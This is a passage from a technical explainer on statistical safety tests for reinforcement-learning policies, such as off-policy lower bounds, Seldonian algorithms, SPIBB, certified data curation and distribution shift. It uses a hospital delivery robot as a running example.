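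If each trip contains ten such choices, b rises to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the same calculation gives a bound of about −39. Restoring the margin to 0.08 would take about 262 million trips.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to reduce this dependence on b. They replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. Cutting down large values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the old one. With Y_i = min(X_i, c) and V the sample variance of the Y values, the bound is

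J(π) ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

A low threshold c discards too much return, while a high one makes the last term of the bound large. The threshold is chosen on a twentieth of the data and the bound is calculated on the rest, because the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the trips it is applied to.

One study compared four bounds on 100,000 simulated runs of a car that has to rock itself out of a valley. Returns ranged from 0 to 1 before weighting, and the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

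| Method | 95% lower bound on return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| New bound with a threshold | 0.154 |

All four lower bounds are valid, but the first two are useless because the return was already known to be nonnegative. The new bound is good, but 100,000 runs of 20 steps is a lot of data for such a simple task. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), the amount of data needed for tight bounds rules this method out in fields such as robotics, where data are scarce.

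Practitioners often use approximations, such as a t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* defends this practice, arguing that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic. The t-test is least accurate when accidents are rare. If a robot completes 50 trips without an accident, the sample variance is zero, so a t-test puts the upper limit on the accident rate at zero, while the exact calculation puts it at 5.8%.

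The engineers can also calculate the bound from action values, which avoids the long products of weights. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) searches a chosen family of value functions for those consistent with the log, then reports the lowest and highest return among them. The interval is valid only if the family includes the candidate's true value function, which the engineers have to assume.

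### An upper bound on cost

For harm, the hospital needs an upper bound instead of a lower one, which makes the threshold trick dangerous. Capping the largest weighted harm values lowers their average, so an upper bound calculated from the capped values could be far too low.

Engineers can avoid this by calculating a lower bound on safety instead of an upper bound on harm directly. For example, they can calculate a lower bound on the share of accident-free trips and subtract it from 1 to get an upper bound on the share of trips with accidents. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) does something similar for returns. It subtracts the highest possible reward from every reward before weighting, so that no term is positive, and adds the highest possible return back at the end.

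This also gives some protection against missing actions. The candidate from the section on logged data uses a goods ramp on 20% of its trips and always tips over there, but the old robot never used the ramp. Reweighting the recorded accidents therefore gives an accident rate of 0. Reweighting the accident-free trips gives an accident-free share of only about 80%, because the log contains no ramp trips. The method treats an action missing from the log as if it always caused an accident, so the upper bound on the accident rate is at least about 20%.

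The hospital can combine the two bounds by approving a policy only if the lower bound on return is high enough and the upper bound on cost is low enough. To keep the total error rate at 5%, it could run each test at the 2.5% level.

### Propose, test and sometimes refuse

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build such tests into the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

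Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where values above 0 are unacceptable. The user chooses what g measures, and the algorithm's designer must ensure that the condition holds.

The usual procedure has three steps, which *High Confidence Policy Improvement* sets out for a minimum return:

1. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged trips to pick one candidate policy.
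2. It calculates the candidate's lower bound on the other four fifths.
3. If the bound meets the requirement, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the existing policy stays in place.

Searching thousands of policies in the first step doesn't weaken the guarantee, because only one of them is tested. Suppose the hospital has 500 logged trips with one choice each, as before, and requires a return of 0.7. The candidate averages 0.80 on the 400 test trips, so its lower bound is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68 and the result is "no solution found". With 1,000 logged trips and the same average, the bound on the 800 test trips is 0.71 and the candidate passes, so the first result reflected only a lack of data.

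Thomas, da Silva and colleagues tested the idea on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. They required that a new dosing policy not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it was under the current policy. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that broke this requirement, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data.

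*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest match to a policy library. Its method selects from a fixed set of candidate policies, without training, for an agent that has to work with unfamiliar teammates. Each of the ℓ candidates undergoes a safety test at level δ/ℓ. The method then selects the candidate with the highest estimated return among those that pass, or outputs "no solution" if none passes.

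One study compared a selection method that uses a safety test with simply choosing the candidate that had the highest estimated return. In a small coordination game, choosing by estimated return alone picked an unacceptable policy 10–25% of the time, depending on the size of the log, while the method with the safety test never did. In a two-player form of blackjack, the safety-tested method rarely approved any policy with fewer than 5,000 recorded games, and it occasionally approved an unacceptable one when it used a t-test and a very small log. In the largest experiment, where two players collect food, it approved a policy in only about three quarters of runs with 10,000 recorded games and the looser t-test. Choosing by estimated return alone was also reliable there with 5,000 games or more, because the requirement was a minimum return, which a high-return policy is more likely to meet.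 The safety test makes the biggest difference when return and safety conflict.

The method needs the exact action probabilities of the policies that produced the log. It also assumes that the teammates behave after deployment as they did in the log.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

"No solution found" rejects a candidate completely, even if the evidence is thin only in a few places. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, make the decision separately for each state and action. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state of the log. Where the count is below a threshold N, it keeps the old policy's probability for that action:

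π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) if count(s, a) < N.

It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

Suppose the old policy takes the corridor 70% of the time at a junction, the lobby 20% and the goods ramp 10%. The log contains 42, 12 and 6 examples of these choices, and the threshold is 10. Because the ramp has too few examples, SPIBB keeps its share at 10% regardless of its estimated value, then gives the other 90% to whichever of the corridor and the lobby has the higher estimate. A variant may lower the ramp's share but not raise it. Laroche and colleagues did not prove that the variant is safe, although it was even safer than the original in their experiments.

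For the original version they prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the old one. The proof needs a very large threshold. To guarantee that the best policy for a model fitted to the log is safe in this sense, every state and action must appear at least

N = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2|S||A|2^{|S|} / δ )

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and V_max is the largest possible size of a return. Their own test world is a 5×5 grid with four actions and γ = 0.95. If returns lie between −1 and 1, the user accepts a shortfall of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, then N is about 8.2 million. SPIBB removes the need for that much data everywhere, but its guarantee still requires a threshold of this order.

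In practice, researchers use far smaller thresholds. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) sets N to 10 because that gave the best compromise in its experiments. With N = 10 in the example above, the theorem allows a shortfall many times the whole range of returns. The good results are therefore evidence about the test environments, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

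SPIBB also returns the old policy unchanged when the logs come from a deterministic policy, because all but one action in each state have a count of zero. The old policy is a sensible default only where people already know that it works, and it has no track record in the new building either.

### The winner's score is too high

The engineers may want to skip the tests and deploy the policy with the highest estimated return. That estimate is usually too high, for the same reason that GPI favours overestimated actions. For equally good policies with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected overestimate is:

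| Policies compared | Overestimate of the winner, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If 50 policies all have a true return of 70 and each estimate has a standard error of 4, the policy with the highest estimate will appear to earn about 79. The last row has as many candidates as LEVER's most thorough strategy in the three-subtask example. Engineers can remove this bias by re-estimating the winning policy's return on trips they didn't use to select it.

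Choosing by lower bound instead of by estimate favours policies with more evidence behind them. In this example, the hospital has 50 candidates and the two most promising are:

| Policy | Estimate | Standard error | 95% lower bound | Lower bound corrected for 50 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 63.6 | 49.1 |
| B | 74 | 2 | 70.7 | 67.8 |

The hospital would choose A if it compared the estimates, but B if it compared the lower bounds. If it requires a return of 70, B appears to qualify, but neither policy does after the correction. This caution means the hospital will tend to keep policies that resemble the ones it has already run, and it would never find out if A were better.

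Researchers who compare estimators face a related question, because an estimator can find excellent policies and also recommend a terrible one. SharpeRatio@k, named after a measure from finance, takes both into account. An estimator picks its k favourite policies, and the score is

(best true return among the k − return of the behaviour policy) / (standard deviation of the k true returns).

Suppose the behaviour policy earns 60. Each estimator's score is the gain of the best of its top three policies over the behaviour policy, divided by the standard deviation of the three. If one estimator's top three truly earn 80, 75 and 70, its score is 20/4.1 = 4.9. If another's earn 82, 70 and 10, its score is 22/31.5 = 0.7. The second estimator's top three include the better policy, but anyone who tries all three will also run the one that earns 10.

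The measure suits organisations that try a shortlist of policies in practice and keep the best. Strict inference-time reuse allows no such trial, so k is 1, the standard deviation is 0 and the score is undefined. Calculating the score also requires the true returns, so engineers can use it to help choose an estimator on old tasks, but not to approve a policy for a new one.

### Certifying the training data

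Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the data from which a policy learns. Their method is for organisations whose logs don't record how unsafe each step was. A person chooses which of two short clips looks safer, and a network learns from many such choices to score whole trips. The method keeps the highest-scoring trips and trains a policy to imitate them.

To decide how many trips to keep, the method draws 200 at random from the log and checks whether each one's total cost exceeded the limit. It starts with the trips in the top 15% of scores and tests whether more than a quarter of them could be unsafe. If that group passes, it tests a larger one, and it stops at the first failure. About 30 of the 200 labelled trips will fall into the top 15%. With the settings Haroon and Fleming use, the group passes only if at most four of those 30 are unsafe, because five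 could too easily occur by chance in a group that is more than a quarter unsafe. If the first group fails, the method falls back on a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The method guarantees that it will certify a group with too many unsafe trips at most 10% of the time. In repeated draws, the highest rate was 7.8%. But on one task, a simulated ant, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were false. Haroon and Fleming therefore advise users to estimate from the 200 labels how often the method would issue a certificate for the same data.

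The certificate covers the training set, not the policy. The trained policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but the method issued a certificate on only four, leaving eight tasks where the policy was safe in the experiment but had no certificate. A policy can also exceed the limit when most or all of the trips it was trained on were safe. For a simulated swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trips were unsafe, yet the resulting policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20. Another method trained only on trips within the limit, and its policies still exceeded the limit on three of 20 tasks.

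A certified dataset still seems useful, because other learning methods can use it. CDT, an existing method, stayed within the limit in all 36 runs on certified selections from four tasks, although it had exceeded the limit by nearly 50% on two of those tasks when it learned from the full data. But the policies in a library are already trained, so certifying the data comes too late to change them. The hospital could learn something from the certificate about how a policy was made, but it would still have to test the policy.

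### Why safe steps don't add up to a safe trip

Haroon and Fleming select whole trips, and they use a simple corridor to prove that selecting or reweighting single steps can fail. At each of the corridor's T steps, the agent can act safely or take a risk, and a trip counts as safe only if every step is safe. The state records the agent's position but not its earlier actions. In the data, a share q of the trips comes from an expert who always acts safely. On the other trips, the agent acts safely with probability p at each step.

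In the simulation, q = 0.2 and p = 0.7, so 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of recorded steps are safe. A policy that imitates these steps has a 76% chance of acting safely at each step, because it can't distinguish the expert's steps from the others. With T = 10, about 22% of the recorded trips are completely safe, but only 0.76¹⁰, or 6%, of the policy's trips are.

Engineers can give safe steps more weight in training. If a safe step counts W times as much as a risky one, the policy's chance of acting safely at each step becomes

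0.76W / (0.76W + 0.24).

To be completely safe on 95% of its trips, the policy needs a chance of at least 0.95^{1/T} at every step:

| Steps per trip | Required safety at each step | Risky steps allowed | Weight W needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.49% | 1 in 195 | 61 |
| 100 | 99.949% | 1 in 1,950 | 616 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 19,500 | 6,156 |

The required weight grows in proportion to the length of the trip, so any fixed maximum fails on a long enough one. With the maximum of 20 that Haroon and Fleming use in their experiments, 85% of ten-step trips are completely safe, compared with 21% of 100-step trips and almost no 1,000-step trips. If engineers instead imitate only the completely safe trips, the policy is always safe in this corridor, whatever its length, as long as the data contain at least one such trip. Real environments are less extreme, because the state often contains some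 information about earlier actions.

The table also shows roughly how much evidence a long task needs. To support a rate below 1 risky step in 19,500 at 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 58,400 steps without a risky one. Testing complete trips takes about as many steps. Supporting a 95% rate of safe trips at the same confidence requires 59 trips, all of them safe, or 59,000 steps if each trip has 1,000.

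### Bounds for the wrong building

All these tests apply only to the distribution that produced the data. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh assume that the environment doesn't change and warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate. If the robot crosses the old floor 299 times without falling, the hospital can be confident about that floor, but even 10,000 more trips across it would be no evidence about the polished one. Likewise, simulated trips support a failure rate only for the simulator.

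Distributionally robust methods try to extend a bound to settings that differ from the data. They consider every environment within a chosen distance of the logged one and report the worst result. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this approach to calculate lower and upper bounds on a policy's return. It sets the distance to account for chance variation in a limited log, but engineers can choose a larger distance to also account for a change of setting, such as a different building.

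A wider distance makes the bound weaker or the test longer. Suppose the hospital accepts a failure rate below 5% in the new building and assumes that the chance of a failed trip is at most a certain number of percentage points higher there than in the old one. The old rate must then be lower by the same amount:

| Assumed increase in the failure rate | Old rate must be below | Clean trips needed in the old building |
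|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 59 |
| 2 points | 3% | 99 |
| 4 points | 1% | 299 |
| 4.9 points | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 5 points or more | Impossible | No number is enough |

Conformal methods have the same trade-off. FAIL-Detect uses them to set its alarm threshold, and researchers have adapted them to off-policy evaluation. Suppose the engineers want a 95% limit on the next trip's longest braking distance and have sorted the distances from 99 trips in the old building from shortest to longest. If the setting does not change, the limit is again the 95th value. If the probability of any outcome may differ by up to three percentage points in the new building, the engineers need the 98th value. For four points they need the 99th, the longest they recorded, and for five the method gives no finite limit.

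On the old floor, every stop from full speed took about one metre, so all of these limits are close to one metre. On the polished floor, the robot needs two metres to stop. The change is far more than five points, because an outcome that never happened on the old floor now happens every time.

### How could anyone know the size of the change?

The guarantee now depends on a number that the logs can't supply. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, work on simple repeated choices where old data may be misleading. For each option they assume a known limit V on the difference between the old and new average rewards,

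|μ_old − μ_new| ≤ V,

and they call such a limit "information-theoretically necessary". They cite proofs that without any prior knowledge of the change, no method that uses old data can always do better than one that learns only from new data. Their agent at least goes on to collect new rewards. A robot with a frozen policy would have to rely on V alone, and if V is too small, its safety bound is wrong and nothing in the old data will reveal it.

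The engineers could get the number from physical knowledge. If the flooring company supplies the friction of the polished floor, the engineers can calculate the braking distance and check it with the short braking test. The friction figure and the test result are both data from the target setting, and they cover only the changes somebody thought to measure. A limit based on friction therefore leaves out the glass walls and the visitors.

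Earlier moves could also provide a limit on how much the failure rate is likely to change. If the organisation has already moved robots into 19 other buildings and measured the change each time, there is a 95% probability that the change in the next building will be no larger than the largest of those 19. This holds only if the new building is comparable to the others, as if all 20 had been drawn at random from the same group. Each building counts as one observation, however many thousands of trips the robots made inside it, so the hospital in the example has only one observation.
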